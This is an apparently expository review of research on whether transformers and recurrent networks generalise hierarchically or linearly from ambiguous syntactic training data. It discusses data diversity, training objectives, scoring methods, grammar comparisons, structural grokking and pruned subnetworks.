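The variety of syntax trees in the data matters as well as the amount of centre embedding. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct trees among the copying examples, keeping all 50,000 examples centre-embedded. Two sentences share a tree if swapping words can turn one into the other, as with *my unicorn loves her rabbit* and *your zebra eats some apples*. With fewer than five trees, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to sentences built like the ones they had copied, but guessed on the rest. Training was unstable between about 5 and 20 trees. With 50 or more, the networks reliably applied the rule to all test sentences. But when 99 per cent of the copying examples were right-branching, greater variety in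 the remaining 1 per cent made the networks settle on the linear rule.

Ahuja and colleagues got a similar result by training transformers on plain present-tense sentences, with no transformation. All 50,000 training sentences fitted both agreement rules. When the sentences came from 120 patterns of word classes, such as determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb, the networks chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time. When the sentences came from 12 patterns, accuracy was about 50 per cent, which means no preference for either rule, regardless of the number of layers.

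To explain this they compared grammars $G$ that could have generated the data $D$, using

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\, p(G)$$

The prior $p(G)$ is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and the likelihood $p(D \mid G)$ is higher for grammars that fit the sentences closely. For 120 patterns, a phrase-structure grammar had a log probability of −1006 (up to a constant), against −1235 for a grammar built on the linear rule, which needed far more rules to cover the same sentences. For 12 patterns, both scored lower than a crude grammar in which any word class may follow any other, which had −172 against their −203 and −220. In both cases the networks behaved as one would expect from the best grammar. Two data sets are little evidence for a general law, and this match does not show that the networks contain a grammar. But it gives a reason why varied data could lead a learner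 with no built-in phrases to generalise in terms of phrases.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) makes the notion of variety more exact. Type diversity counts the different ways the training data build a phrase of a given type. The noun phrases *a cat* and *the mice* are built in the same way, but *a cat on a mat* is built differently. Transformers learned to translate English sentences into a logical notation. In training, a noun with a prepositional phrase appeared only as an object (*Noah ate the cake on the plate*), and in the test it appeared as a subject (*The pizza in the oven burned*). The researchers then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data step by step, but never the tested kind.

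| Training sentences, each row including the additions above it | Mean accuracy on the new subjects (12 seeds) |
|---|---|
| original kinds, with as many words as the largest set | 1.7% |
| + phrases like *eating a bone*, on subjects | 6.2% |
| + the same phrases on objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses | 55.4% |
| + plural nouns | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two made-up kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

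The tenses are a control because they add no new kind of noun phrase, and their gain of four points is well within the variation between seeds. The first row controls for the size of the data. The step from 6.2 to 16.8 per cent shows that phrases like *eating a bone* helped most once they occurred on both subjects and objects, which gives a learner evidence that the two positions accept the same phrases. Moisio and colleagues repeated the comparison on 120 variants of a simpler artificial language and found that accuracy rose with type diversity about equally for new words and for new structures. Earlier studies had concluded that new structures are inherently harder for transformers, but Moisio and colleagues attribute the gap to data sets with hundreds of nouns and only two or three kinds of noun phrase. Their test measures whether a model learns where a familiar kind of phrase may appear.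 It does not pit a linear rule against a hierarchical one, so it supports Qin and colleagues' conclusion only by analogy.

The data effect also appears in natural text, where it is smaller. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, used a parser to remove from English Wikipedia all sentences in which a noun comes between a subject and its verb, along with deeply embedded ones. They trained one small GPT-2 transformer on this filtered text and another on text in which half the sentences were of the removed kinds, then continued training both on filtered text. On minimal pairs that test agreement across an intervening noun, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the first network scored 56.0 per cent and the second 61.5. When the initial training text was German, Russian or Japanese, the corresponding gain in English was 0.5 to 1.7 points.

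### A bias is a relation between a network and a data set

Mitchell's definition of bias concerns a choice among generalisations that fit the training examples, so a statement such as "transformers generalise linearly" is incomplete unless it specifies those examples. Qin and colleagues' transformers generalised linearly with one set of copying examples and hierarchically with another, though neither set ruled out either question rule.

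DuSell and Cotterell point out that in one sense a bias always belongs to the learner, since for any training set someone could construct an algorithm that ignores its hints. Both views are compatible if a bias is treated as a function that takes a data set and returns a preference. Architecture is then one influence on that function. The claim that LSTMs are less hierarchical than transformers means that their preferences differ in the same direction over a reasonable range of data sets. A comparison on a single training set can't establish this, because the difference might reverse on another.

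The obvious experiment is to train LSTMs, GRUs and transformers on the same series of mixtures, with the share of centre-embedded copying examples rising from 0 to 100%, and find the share at which each architecture changes its rule. Nobody appears to have published it. Qin and colleagues, Moisio and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues all used only transformers. The nearest evidence on recurrent networks comes from McCoy and colleagues (2018), who compared data with and without agreement and found that these networks also respond to indirect evidence. That comparison leaves open whether recurrent networks respond to centre embedding as strongly as transformers do, or at the same proportions.

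One published comparison, *Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022), suggests that LSTMs and transformers may respond differently to cues in the training data. Mueller and colleagues trained one-layer versions of both from scratch on English and German questions. The LSTM's first-word accuracy was 0.11 in English and 0.33 in German, while the transformer's was 0.07 and 0.05. They credit the difference between the languages to German case endings, which mark a noun's role in the sentence. The commas that enclose relative clauses in written German might also have helped, since McCoy and colleagues had found that brackets around phrases helped a GRU with questions. Whichever cue mattered, the LSTM seems to have used it and the transformer did not.

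### What a score counts

The scoring method can also reverse the result. DuSell and Cotterell trained ordinary transformers, without a stack, to predict every word of the statement and the question. On the English generalisation set, these networks gave the main clause's auxiliary an average probability of 0.645 as the first word, and the first auxiliary 0.355, which favours the hierarchical rule. But they gave the complete question predicted by the hierarchical rule a probability of only 0.005, and the complete linear question 0.112, which favours the linear rule. About 88 per cent of the probability went to outputs that follow neither rule from start to finish.

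These figures are probabilities, whereas the usual method is greedy decoding, in which the network produces its most likely word at each step and the experimenter marks the result right or wrong. Greedy decoding hides how strongly the network favours a word. Suppose one network gives the correct auxiliary a probability of 0.51 in every test sentence and another gives it 0.99, with the rest going to the other auxiliary. Both would have a first-word accuracy of 100 per cent. If the first network's probability fell to 0.49, its accuracy would fall to zero, although the network had hardly changed. Near-ties do occur, since DuSell and Cotterell's LSTMs gave each of the two auxiliaries 0.497 on average. Those LSTMs had also failed to learn the in-distribution task, however, so the tie is weak evidence about their bias.

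DuSell and Cotterell's alternative is to average the probability that the network $M$ gives to the right output $y$ for each input $x$ in the test set $D$:

$$\text{full accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} p_M(y \mid x)$$

This measure penalises long outputs because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. *Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?* has ten items, counting the question mark. If a network gives each correct item a probability of 0.95, the whole question gets 0.95^10, or about 0.60, although greedy decoding would still produce it perfectly. Both methods are valid, but a probability from one study can't be compared directly with a greedy score from another. Each result also needs to be reported with the corresponding figure for the linear rule.

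### More than two rules

A hierarchical score of 10 per cent does not always mean a linear score of 90 per cent. It roughly did in Mueller and colleagues' experiments, because the share of outputs that began as the hierarchical rule predicts and the share that began as the linear rule predicts added up to about 100 per cent. Qin and colleagues' guessing networks and DuSell and Cotterell's full-sentence figures are counterexamples.

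A network may score highly without learning the hierarchical rule, because a rule that does not mention phrases may give the same answers on every test sentence. Ahuja and colleagues found such a rule for the tense task. In McCoy and colleagues' data, the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so a network can get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun. Ahuja and colleagues trained one transformer to predict every word and another to predict only the output sentence, and the second scored nearly as well on tense as the first. A simple classifier could recover the words' grammatical categories from the first network's final layer with 99 per cent accuracy, but from the second's with only about 50 per cent. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the second network had not learned the hierarchical rule at all.

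Scoring every verb can show whether a model is just making verbs agree with the first noun. In *my zebras that the yak amuses swim*, this first-noun rule gets *swim* right but turns *amuses* into *amuse*. On Ahuja and colleagues' agreement test, a baseline that always follows the rule gets every verb in a sentence right 33 per cent of the time, and the transformers trained on 120 sentence patterns did much better. Qin and colleagues scored only the main verb in their tense experiment, so the first-noun rule could also explain the high scores there.

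Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that other rules could also handle the test sentences in their question task. One such rule fronts the second auxiliary if *who* or *that* comes before the first auxiliary, and otherwise fronts the first. This rule uses only word order. It fits every training question, because those questions never have a relative clause on the subject. It also gives the right first word throughout the generalisation set, because each subject there has exactly one relative clause with exactly one auxiliary. A sentence with one relative clause inside another would distinguish it from the correct rule. In *the newts who do see the yak who doesn't fly do swim*, it fronts *doesn't* instead of the final *do*. The standard test contains no such sentence, because its grammar does not nest modifiers. There is no evidence that a network has learned this rule, but a high score on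 the test cannot exclude it.

### A test without a real linear option: the German passive

In the passive task, the network turns an active sentence into a passive one. The hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, so *her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail* becomes *her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns*. The linear rule moves the second noun phrase, which gives *my unicorns were annoyed by her walruses*. Both rules fit the training sentences because none has a prepositional phrase on the subject, so the second noun phrase is always the object.

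Mueller and colleagues translated the task into German, where the two rules already differ in the training data. In the training sentence *Ihr Esel unterhielt meinen Salamander* ("your donkey entertained my salamander"), the second noun phrase, *meinen Salamander*, is in the accusative, the case for direct objects. In the passive it becomes nominative, the case for subjects: *Mein Salamander wurde von ihrem Esel unterhalten*. In the test sentence *Unsere Papageie bei meinen Dinosauriern bedauerten unsere Esel* ("our parrots near my dinosaurs pitied our donkeys"), the second noun phrase, *meinen Dinosauriern*, is in the dative because the preposition *bei* requires that case.

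DuSell and Cotterell noticed that the second noun phrase never appears in the dative in training. For that position, networks can learn from the training data only how to turn an accusative into a nominative, which does not apply to the dative *meinen Dinosauriern*. The only accusative in the test sentence is the object, *unsere Esel*, so a network that has learned to front the accusative phrase gives the hierarchical answer without locating the object by its place in the sentence. Some forms are also ambiguous. For example, *den Löwen* can mean one lion in the accusative or several in the dative, so two different passives can be right. The answer key also contained wrong forms of *Löwe* and *Rabe*, which DuSell and Cotterell corrected before running the task again.

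The table gives object-noun accuracy, which is the share of outputs with the object's noun in second place, or the probability of this in DuSell and Cotterell's runs. The figures in brackets are full-sentence accuracy on the in-distribution test.

| Network, trained from scratch | Study | English passive | German passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | Mueller and colleagues | 0.05 (0.97) | 0.44 (0.97) |
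| Transformer, encoder-decoder | Mueller and colleagues | 0.04 (0.98) | 0.07 (0.98) |
| Simple RNN, next-word prediction | DuSell and Cotterell | 0.06 (0.93) | 0.12 (0.92) |
| LSTM, next-word prediction | DuSell and Cotterell | 0.06 (0.01) | 0.78 (0.22) |
| Transformer, next-word prediction | DuSell and Cotterell | 0.53 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.99) |

The German scores are higher in every row, as expected if the task makes the linear answer hard to produce. These scores could be misleading. In the last row, a transformer that was undecided in English looks perfectly hierarchical in German, although it gave the complete correct sentence a probability of almost zero. The flaw also undermines the most striking contrast between architectures in Mueller and colleagues' results, the LSTM's 0.44 against the transformer's 0.07. The LSTM may have had a stronger preference for objects, or it may have relied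 more on case endings.

Low scores on this task are still informative. Mueller and colleagues' transformer moved the second noun phrase in about 93 per cent of the German test sentences, even though it had never seen that phrase's grammatical case in that position. So the unfamiliar case did not stop every network from applying the linear rule, and a network that applied it anyway must have had a firm preference for word order. DuSell and Cotterell left the task out of their main results.

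### What an n-gram baseline adds

An n-gram model predicts each word from a fixed number of words before it, by counting what followed them in training. It cannot represent phrases or clauses, so if it passes a test of structure, a network could also pass without representing them. Frank and Mathis worried about this in the 2001 experiment, and Mueller and colleagues share the worry about tests that only require choosing between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. Both teams therefore had their networks produce the whole question.

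Requiring a model to produce the question does not fully close the gap if only the first word is scored. Suppose an n-gram model processes the statement, the marker and the question as one sequence and looks back six items. After *the newts who don't fly do see my yak*, its window contains *do see my yak*, the full stop and the marker, but not *don't*. From training examples such as *the newts do see my yak*, the model has learned that *do* comes next. It begins the question with *do*, as the hierarchical rule requires, because the main auxiliary happens to be the nearer one.

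The same model would fail on *the newts do see my yak who does fly*, where the main auxiliary is too far back. The in-distribution test includes such sentences, so a first-word score on the generalisation set means little unless the network is also nearly perfect in distribution. A recurrent network whose state favours recent words could take the same shortcut. The GRU with location-based attention from the 2020 study may have done so, since it scored high on questions but low in distribution. Scoring an n-gram model on both sets would help to show whether the GRU's preference for the main auxiliary was only a preference for the later one.

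## What the network is trained to predict

A training objective determines which words a network has to predict, and therefore which mistakes training corrects. McCoy and colleagues and Petty and Frank trained encoder-decoder networks to predict only the output sentence. In 2023, Shikhar Murty and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers on the same kind of ambiguous data for much longer, and these did adopt the hierarchical rule. However, these networks were also trained to predict every word of the statement as well as the question. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that earlier work had overlooked this difference, and tested whether it mattered.

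### One example under five objectives

Their example pairs the statement *my walrus does move the dogs that do wait* with the question *does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?* The pair forms a sequence of 21 items. The statement and its full stop are items 1 to 10, the marker is item 11, and the question and its question mark are items 12 to 21.

Training reduces the loss, a sum with one term for each item the network has to predict. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right item, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing and a confident wrong one adds a lot. Under language modelling, the loss for this pair is

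$$-\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th item. Sequence-to-sequence training keeps only the terms from $i = 12$ to $21$.

| Objective | What the network has to predict | Terms in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | every item of the statement, the marker and the question | 21 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | the question, from an encoder's vectors for the statement | 10 |
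| Prefix language modelling | the question, with a single decoder that also processes the statement | 10 |
| Sequence classification | only which of the four auxiliaries begins the question | 1 |
| Cloze completion | the gaps in *__ my walrus __ move the dogs that __ wait?* (*does*, "no word", *do*) | 3 |

Apart from the sequence-to-sequence networks, all of these were single transformers in which each position draws only on earlier ones. Prefix language modelling is a useful control because it uses the same kind of network and the same sequence as language modelling, and differs only in leaving out the first eleven terms of the loss.

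Those eleven terms can give a lower loss to a network that finds the subject of a verb. For example, a network might be trained to copy *my walrus that the newts do amuse does giggle* and have reached the word *amuse*. If it has learned that an auxiliary comes next, but nothing about agreement, it can only split its probability evenly among *do*, *don't*, *does* and *doesn't*, for a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. A network that connects the auxiliary to *walrus* splits its probability between *does* and *doesn't*, which lowers the loss to log 2, or about 0.69. A network that follows the nearest noun, *newts*, puts most of its probability on *do* and *don't*, so its loss is high. The sequence-to-sequence objective has no such term for the statement, and the network can copy *does* from the input when it produces the output.

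### Results on five tasks

Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on English questions, German questions, passives, tense and a task they added, simple agreement, in which the network continues a beginning such as *my zebra by the yaks* with a verb. They ran each combination of task and training objective with five random seeds, and on the first four tasks they trained for 24 passes through 100,000 examples. They left out sequence-to-sequence training on simple agreement, because that task has no separate input, and the cloze method on passives, because a passive differs from its active sentence in too many places.

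Nearly all the networks solved the in-distribution test, but only language modelling gave high generalisation scores on all five tasks. Its average score was close to 100 per cent on German questions, passives and simple agreement, and about 75 per cent on English questions and on tense. Sequence-to-sequence training also did well on tense, and prefix language modelling did well on passives, but the tense result is doubtful because the first-noun rule would produce the same score. Ahuja and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could reproduce that of each network trained on tense. The match improved throughout training for the language model and stayed poor for the sequence-to-sequence network.

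Some of the five networks scored 100 per cent on English questions and others much less, so the average of 75 per cent does not describe a typical run. Results also varied between runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), where most six-layer transformers trained on a version of the question task ended at 100 per cent and a few at 0.

The other four objectives could have failed because the network was a poor size for them. Ahuja and colleagues checked this by varying the number of layers from 2 to 16, the number of attention heads per layer from 2 to 32 and the length of the vectors from 64 to 1,024, changing one setting at a time. On English questions, no setting matched the 76 per cent that language modelling had reached with the default settings. The closest was prefix language modelling with 12 layers, which averaged 60 per cent. Three of its five runs were perfect, so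 the other two must have scored about zero. When runs tend to either succeed or fail almost completely, five are too few to distinguish 60 per cent from 76.

On German questions and passives, prefix language modelling did as well as language modelling when each position in the statement drew only on earlier positions. It failed when positions could also draw on later words. So predicting the words of the statement helps but is not always necessary. The evidence against the sequence-to-sequence objective is firmer, since none of its runs on English questions was perfect at any size. However, the sequence-to-sequence transformers had an encoder as well as a decoder, so that comparison changes the architecture along with the loss.

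### The same GRU under two objectives

The 2024 preprint of the study includes one experiment on a recurrent network. Ahuja and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU on the English question task, once with language modelling, which predicts every word, and once with the sequence-to-sequence objective, which predicts only the output. Each run made 24 passes through the data. Only the GRU trained with language modelling generalised hierarchically.

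McCoy and colleagues' GRU without attention almost always fronted the first auxiliary, while Murty and colleagues' transformers came to front the main clause's auxiliary. But the GRU was trained to predict only the output, whereas the transformers were trained to predict the input as well. A GRU trained on the transformers' objective also fronts the main clause's auxiliary. At least part of the apparent difference in hierarchical bias between the architectures therefore came from the difference in training objectives.

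Petty and Frank's comparison avoids this problem because they trained all their networks to predict only the output. Their transformers still scored lower on questions than the best GRU. Together with the GRU experiment, this means the ranking may hold only for sequence-to-sequence training.

The GRU result refutes the strong claim that a sequential recurrent network needs a tree to generalise hierarchically from ambiguous questions. It can't support the general claim that language modelling gives recurrent networks a hierarchical bias, because it covers only one recurrent unit and one task, the one on which GRUs had already varied most. Much of that variation came from the type of attention, and the preprint's description of the experiment does not specify whether the sequence-to-sequence GRU had attention. Ahuja and colleagues present the result as training curves, without giving final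 accuracies or the number of runs in the text, and they left the experiment out of the 2025 journal version.

The tense task is the more serious gap, because the main evidence against a general hierarchical bias in recurrent networks came from it. Training a GRU on this task with language modelling would show whether the training objective caused that result too.

### Three architectures with one objective

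DuSell and Cotterell came closer to such a test in 2025, though without a GRU. They trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on language modelling, with about 200,000 weights per network and five runs of each. In their version of the tense task, every verb has a form of *do*, so *some newts by our yak did smile* becomes *some newts by our yak do smile*. The table shows the average probability that each network gave to a completely correct output on the in-distribution test, and to the decisive word on the generalisation set. For tense, the figures come from sampled outputs, which also had to have the right length and word classes.

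| Task | Network | In-distribution, whole output | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | Simple RNN | 0.465 | 0.659 | 0.315 |
| English questions | LSTM | 0.003 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| English questions | Transformer | 0.999 | 0.645 | 0.355 |
| German questions | Simple RNN | 0.324 | 0.845 | 0.110 |
| German questions | LSTM | 0.234 | 0.992 | 0.003 |
| German questions | Transformer | 0.996 | 0.868 | 0.003 |
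| Tense with *do* | Simple RNN | 0.508 | 0.039 | 0.918 |
| Tense with *do* | LSTM | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.463 |
| Tense with *do* | Transformer | 0.998 | 0.145 | 0.854 |

When the networks are trained on the same objective, their preference for the hierarchical or linear rule depends more on the task than on the architecture. All three networks favour the hierarchical rule on German questions and the linear rule on tense. On English questions, the simple RNN and the transformer have almost the same preference, and both vary widely between runs.

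The recurrent networks had not learned the tasks, though, so their figures are weak evidence about bias. DuSell and Cotterell attribute this failure to the bottleneck of a fixed-size state, which a transformer does not have. That can't be the full explanation, because McCoy and colleagues' GRU and LSTM without attention had the same bottleneck and still got most in-distribution outputs completely right. Those networks were larger and were scored more leniently. The GRU in the preprint may also have chosen first words well without being able to copy whole sentences, which first-word accuracy does not measure.

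The transformer results on tense also show that the language-modelling objective does not guarantee hierarchical generalisation by itself. Ahuja and colleagues' models averaged about 75 per cent on the original tense task, while DuSell and Cotterell's gave the hierarchical answer a probability of only 0.145 on their own version. DuSell and Cotterell's transformers had far fewer weights and stopped training early, and the verb forms were different, so the gap has several possible causes. Qin and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained their models on language modelling, and the outcome still depended on the training data.

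### Why predicting whole sentences might favour phrases

Ahuja and colleagues propose that a network trained to predict whole sentences learns the simplest account of how those sentences arise, and that for varied data this account uses phrases. The linear rule looks simpler for a single decision, such as which auxiliary to front. But when the network must predict every word, a grammar that defines a noun phrase once and reuses it wherever one can occur may be simpler than one that lists each sequence separately.

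Their evidence is the grammar comparison, in which a grammar's score, or posterior probability, is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The method comes from Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier (2011), who had compared grammars for speech addressed to children. The prior multiplies the probabilities of all the choices needed to write the grammar down:

$$p(G) = p(n) \prod_{a=1}^{n} \Big[ p(m_a)\, p(q_a) \prod_{j=1}^{m_a} p(r_{a,j}) \Big]$$

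Here $n$ is the number of symbols for phrases and other intermediate units, $m_a$ is the number of rules that expand symbol $a$, $q_a$ is the list of those rules' probabilities, and $r_{a,j}$ is what the $j$-th rule for $a$ produces. The probability $p(n)$ is $0.5^n$, so each extra symbol halves the prior. For the varied data, the hierarchical grammar needed 25 symbols and 38 rules, while the regular grammar needed 41 symbols and 63 rules. The regular grammar builds a sentence strictly from left to right, one word class at a time, and makes each verb agree with the most recent noun. Its 16 extra symbols alone make it $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times less probable before any data are considered.

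The likelihood multiplies the probabilities that the grammar gives to each sentence pattern in the data. A grammar's score is its prior times this likelihood, so complexity lowers the score once, while a poor fit lowers it with every pattern. Suppose a simple grammar has a prior of $2^{-12}$ and gives each pattern a probability of 1/32, while a complex one has a prior of $2^{-20}$ and gives each pattern 1/16. With 4 patterns, the scores are $2^{-32}$ and $2^{-36}$, so the simple grammar is 16 times more probable. With 12 patterns, they are $2^{-72}$ and $2^{-68}$, so the complex grammar is 16 times more probable.

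The comparison includes two extreme grammars. One lists the patterns in the data, and the other, the one-state grammar, lets any word class follow any other. The figures are natural logarithms, and values closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | 120 patterns: prior | 120 patterns: likelihood | 120 patterns: total | 12 patterns: prior | 12 patterns: likelihood | 12 patterns: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
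| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular, nearest-noun agreement | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

With 120 patterns, the regular grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one but scores worse overall because it is larger. With 12 patterns, a one-state regular grammar with no agreement rule fits worse than the hierarchical grammar by 87 but is better by 118 on the prior, so it scores better overall. In both cases the transformers behaved as the better-scoring grammar would predict.

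The ranking did not change under 49 other settings of the prior. It depends more on how well the grammars are written. When Ahuja and colleagues ran a search that merges symbols wherever this improves the score, the hierarchical grammar's lead on 120 patterns shrank from 229 to 67. On 12 patterns the merged hierarchical grammar overtook the one-state grammar, but only because it no longer followed the hierarchical rule and also produced sentences that only nearest-noun agreement allows.

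This account leaves out the architecture. The scores depend only on the data and the grammars, so they are the same for a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer of any depth. But after training on the 12 patterns, a two-layer transformer followed the linear rule almost every time, while transformers with more than four layers had no preference. Something in the network, or in how training changes it, must explain this difference.

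The experiments also did not include the hardest test of this account, which is whether transformers adopt the linear rule when the linear grammar is the best one. The grammar with nearest-noun agreement did not come first on either data set. The comparison covers only simple agreement, because question formation involves pairs of sentences and would have required a more complex kind of grammar. The explanation is therefore untested on question formation, where the objective had its clearest effect on a recurrent network. Ahuja and colleagues describe the link between the best grammar and the rule a transformer learns as a correlation, although their pruning experiments did find parts of a trained network that follow each rule.

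### Predicting meanings

Children learn sentences together with their meanings, which suggests training networks on meanings too. Aditya Yedetore and Najoung Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, compared transformers trained on sentences alone with transformers trained on sentences and their meanings. Adding meanings strengthened the preference for the hierarchical rule.

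Training on meanings also changed the evidence in the data, so the effect is not due purely to the objective. A representation of what *the newts who don't fly do see my yak* means has to record that the newts do the seeing, which connects *see* to *newts* across the relative clause. The words alone give only indirect evidence of this link, through agreement. Meanings may therefore provide some of the information that McCoy and colleagues gave their tree-structured GRU as parse trees.

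Training a network to produce meanings does not guarantee that it will learn the hierarchical rule. Petty and Frank's transformers learned to translate sentences into a logical notation, but still connected *himself* to the nearest noun. The meanings in their training data fitted both the hierarchical rule and the nearest-noun rule, so they could not help a network choose between them. Images may also provide evidence for the hierarchical rule. Yamaguchi and colleagues list access to vision among the factors known to promote hierarchical generalisation, citing Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2025).

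## When training is finished, and how much runs differ

A score on the generalisation set describes a network at the point when its training ended, and experimenters have chosen that point in different ways. They may treat training as finished when the loss stops falling, when accuracy on in-distribution data stops rising, or when the network's answers on the generalisation set stop changing. Early stopping relies on in-distribution data because experimenters who stopped training when the generalisation score looked right would be selecting the rule they wanted to test for.

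These three points can lie far apart. Qin and colleagues tracked all three in transformers trained on the original question data. Loss and in-distribution accuracy levelled off in much the same way in every run, and at that point every run scored 0 per cent on the generalisation set, meaning every network fronted the first auxiliary. Generalisation scores rose only later, and in many runs they swung widely until training ended at 300,000 steps. (A step is one update of the weights, here based on eight examples.) An experimenter who stopped when the loss levelled off would have concluded that transformers always adopt the linear rule.

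McCoy and colleagues' stopping criterion makes such a conclusion likely for any network that changes its rule late. A network with 100 per cent validation accuracy cannot improve on it, so its training ended at the minimum of 30,000 batches. That is 150,000 examples, or one and a half passes through the training set. Qin and colleagues' transformers processed 2.4 million examples, sixteen times as many.

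### Transformers that change their rule late

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) named the late change structural grokking in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. Alethea Power and colleagues had introduced the word *grokking* in 2022 for networks that memorise a small set of sums and only much later learn to do new ones. In structural grokking, the network already handles new examples of the trained kinds before it changes the rule it applies to the withheld kind.

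Murty and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers on McCoy and colleagues' question and tense data. They used ten random seeds for each depth and ran every model for 300,000 steps. At the best depth, average accuracy on questions rose from below 40 per cent, at the point where early stopping would have ended training, to nearly 90 per cent at the end. On tense it rose from below 50 to nearly 80 per cent. Accuracy also improved late in training on a third task, in which the network had to close nested brackets of twenty types.

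Murty and colleagues counted the runs at each depth whose generalisation accuracy passed 80 per cent at some point in training. Most runs at middle depths did, while the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. Later studies that adopted their settings used six layers for questions and four for tense.

Murty and colleagues measured three properties of the networks every 3,000 steps to see what distinguished the successful depths. The weights grew larger and attention became more concentrated on a few words at every depth, so neither property predicted success. The third property, how closely a tree-shaped computation could reproduce the network's own, was highest at the best depth. The best-fitting trees came close to the correct parse trees even in networks that failed the test. A network can therefore organise its computation roughly along the right phrases without using them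 to choose the auxiliary.

These results were a reply to Petty and Frank, who had concluded that transformers generalise linearly, and to Mueller, Frank and colleagues, who had found the same in 2022. Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to stopping training too early and to using transformers that were either too shallow (one to three layers) or too deep (twelve layers).

The reply shows that transformers trained from scratch can come to prefer the hierarchical rule. It explains the earlier scores less well, because the training objective also differed. Ahuja and colleagues trained sequence-to-sequence transformers on English questions for the same 300,000 steps, and none solved the task at any depth. Longer training and a better depth were therefore not enough without a change of objective.

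The figures of nearly 90 and nearly 80 per cent are also somewhat high as estimates of what transformers usually do. Each comes from the best of five depths, chosen by the generalisation score itself. The count of successful runs is inflated too, because it includes runs that passed 80 per cent once and then fell back.

### Two rules inside one network

During the delay, a network's answers follow the linear rule, although something inside it is evidently changing. Ahuja and colleagues investigated this by pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network and testing what remains. Their transformers had 48 attention heads, eight in each of six layers. They attached a gate to every head, froze the network's weights, and trained the gates with a penalty for each one left open. By the end every gate was fully open or fully closed, leaving a subset of the original heads with their weights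 unchanged.

The subset's behaviour depends on the examples used to train the gates. Ahuja and colleagues compared three choices of examples, using a network that had trained for 15,000 steps and did not yet generalise hierarchically.

| What the gates were trained to do | Accuracy on the generalisation set |
|---|---|
| no pruning (the whole network) | 30% |
| fit the ambiguous training data | 23% |
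| fit 100 examples from the generalisation set | 100% |
| fit the training data but get those 100 examples wrong | 0% |

The last subset still scored 100 per cent on the in-distribution test, so its behaviour matched the linear rule exactly. The subset in the row above followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, although the whole network did so less than a third of the time.

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning on copies of the network saved every 1,000 steps. They could find a linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and a hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5 per cent. Apart from some early fluctuations, they could then find both until the end of training. The linear subnetwork remained even when the whole network had come close to following the hierarchical rule.

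The gates were trained on hierarchical answers, so they might have created the hierarchical subnetwork instead of finding it. Two controls suggest they did not. Pruning networks with random weights failed for all three choices of examples. Ahuja and colleagues also added 10,000 questions consistent only with the hierarchical rule to the training data of a new network, and could not find a linear subnetwork in it, even after trying 128 settings of the pruning method. When they instead added questions consistent only with the linear rule, they found no hierarchical subnetwork. The two subnetworks therefore seem to coexist because the original training data fit both rules.

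This result does not hold for every transformer. Results were similar with 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer, but with one head per layer pruning found neither subnetwork, even though the whole network averaged 0.7 on the generalisation set, against 0.6 with four heads. Pruning also acts on attention heads, so it can't be used directly on a plain GRU or LSTM. Something similar may happen in recurrent networks, since the LSTMs in the 2018 experiments fronted the first auxiliary even though their final states also identified the main clause's auxiliary.

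It is still unclear why networks learn the hierarchical rule late or not at all. Ahuja and colleagues argued that a hierarchical grammar explains varied data more simply, but they did not explain the delay. Qin and colleagues object that simplicity alone explains neither the delay nor the differences between runs. They attribute both to the mixture of copying examples, some of which favour the linear rule and some the hierarchical one. They argue that when nearly all the examples favour one rule, the network learns it without a gradual transition.

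### Runs that settle and runs that do not

Qin and colleagues measured how much a run changes its mind, so to speak, with total variation, a quantity from signal processing. They tested each network on the generalisation set every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change from one test to the next:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left| \mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1} \right|$$

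Here $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy at test $t$, and $T$ is the set of tests, about 150 in a run of 300,000 steps. If accuracy climbs once from 0 to 1 and stays there, the total variation is about 1/150, or 0.007, whether the climb is sudden or gradual. If accuracy alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 from one test to the next, the total variation is about 0.6. A low value shows that a run was steady, but not which rule the network settled on.

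Fifty runs were trained on each of five mixtures of copying examples. In all five, the stable runs ended at either 100 or 0 per cent. The mixture affected how many runs adopted each rule and how many remained unstable. Intermediate scores came from unstable runs, whose final scores depended partly on where they were in a swing when training ended. The tense task gave a similar pattern.

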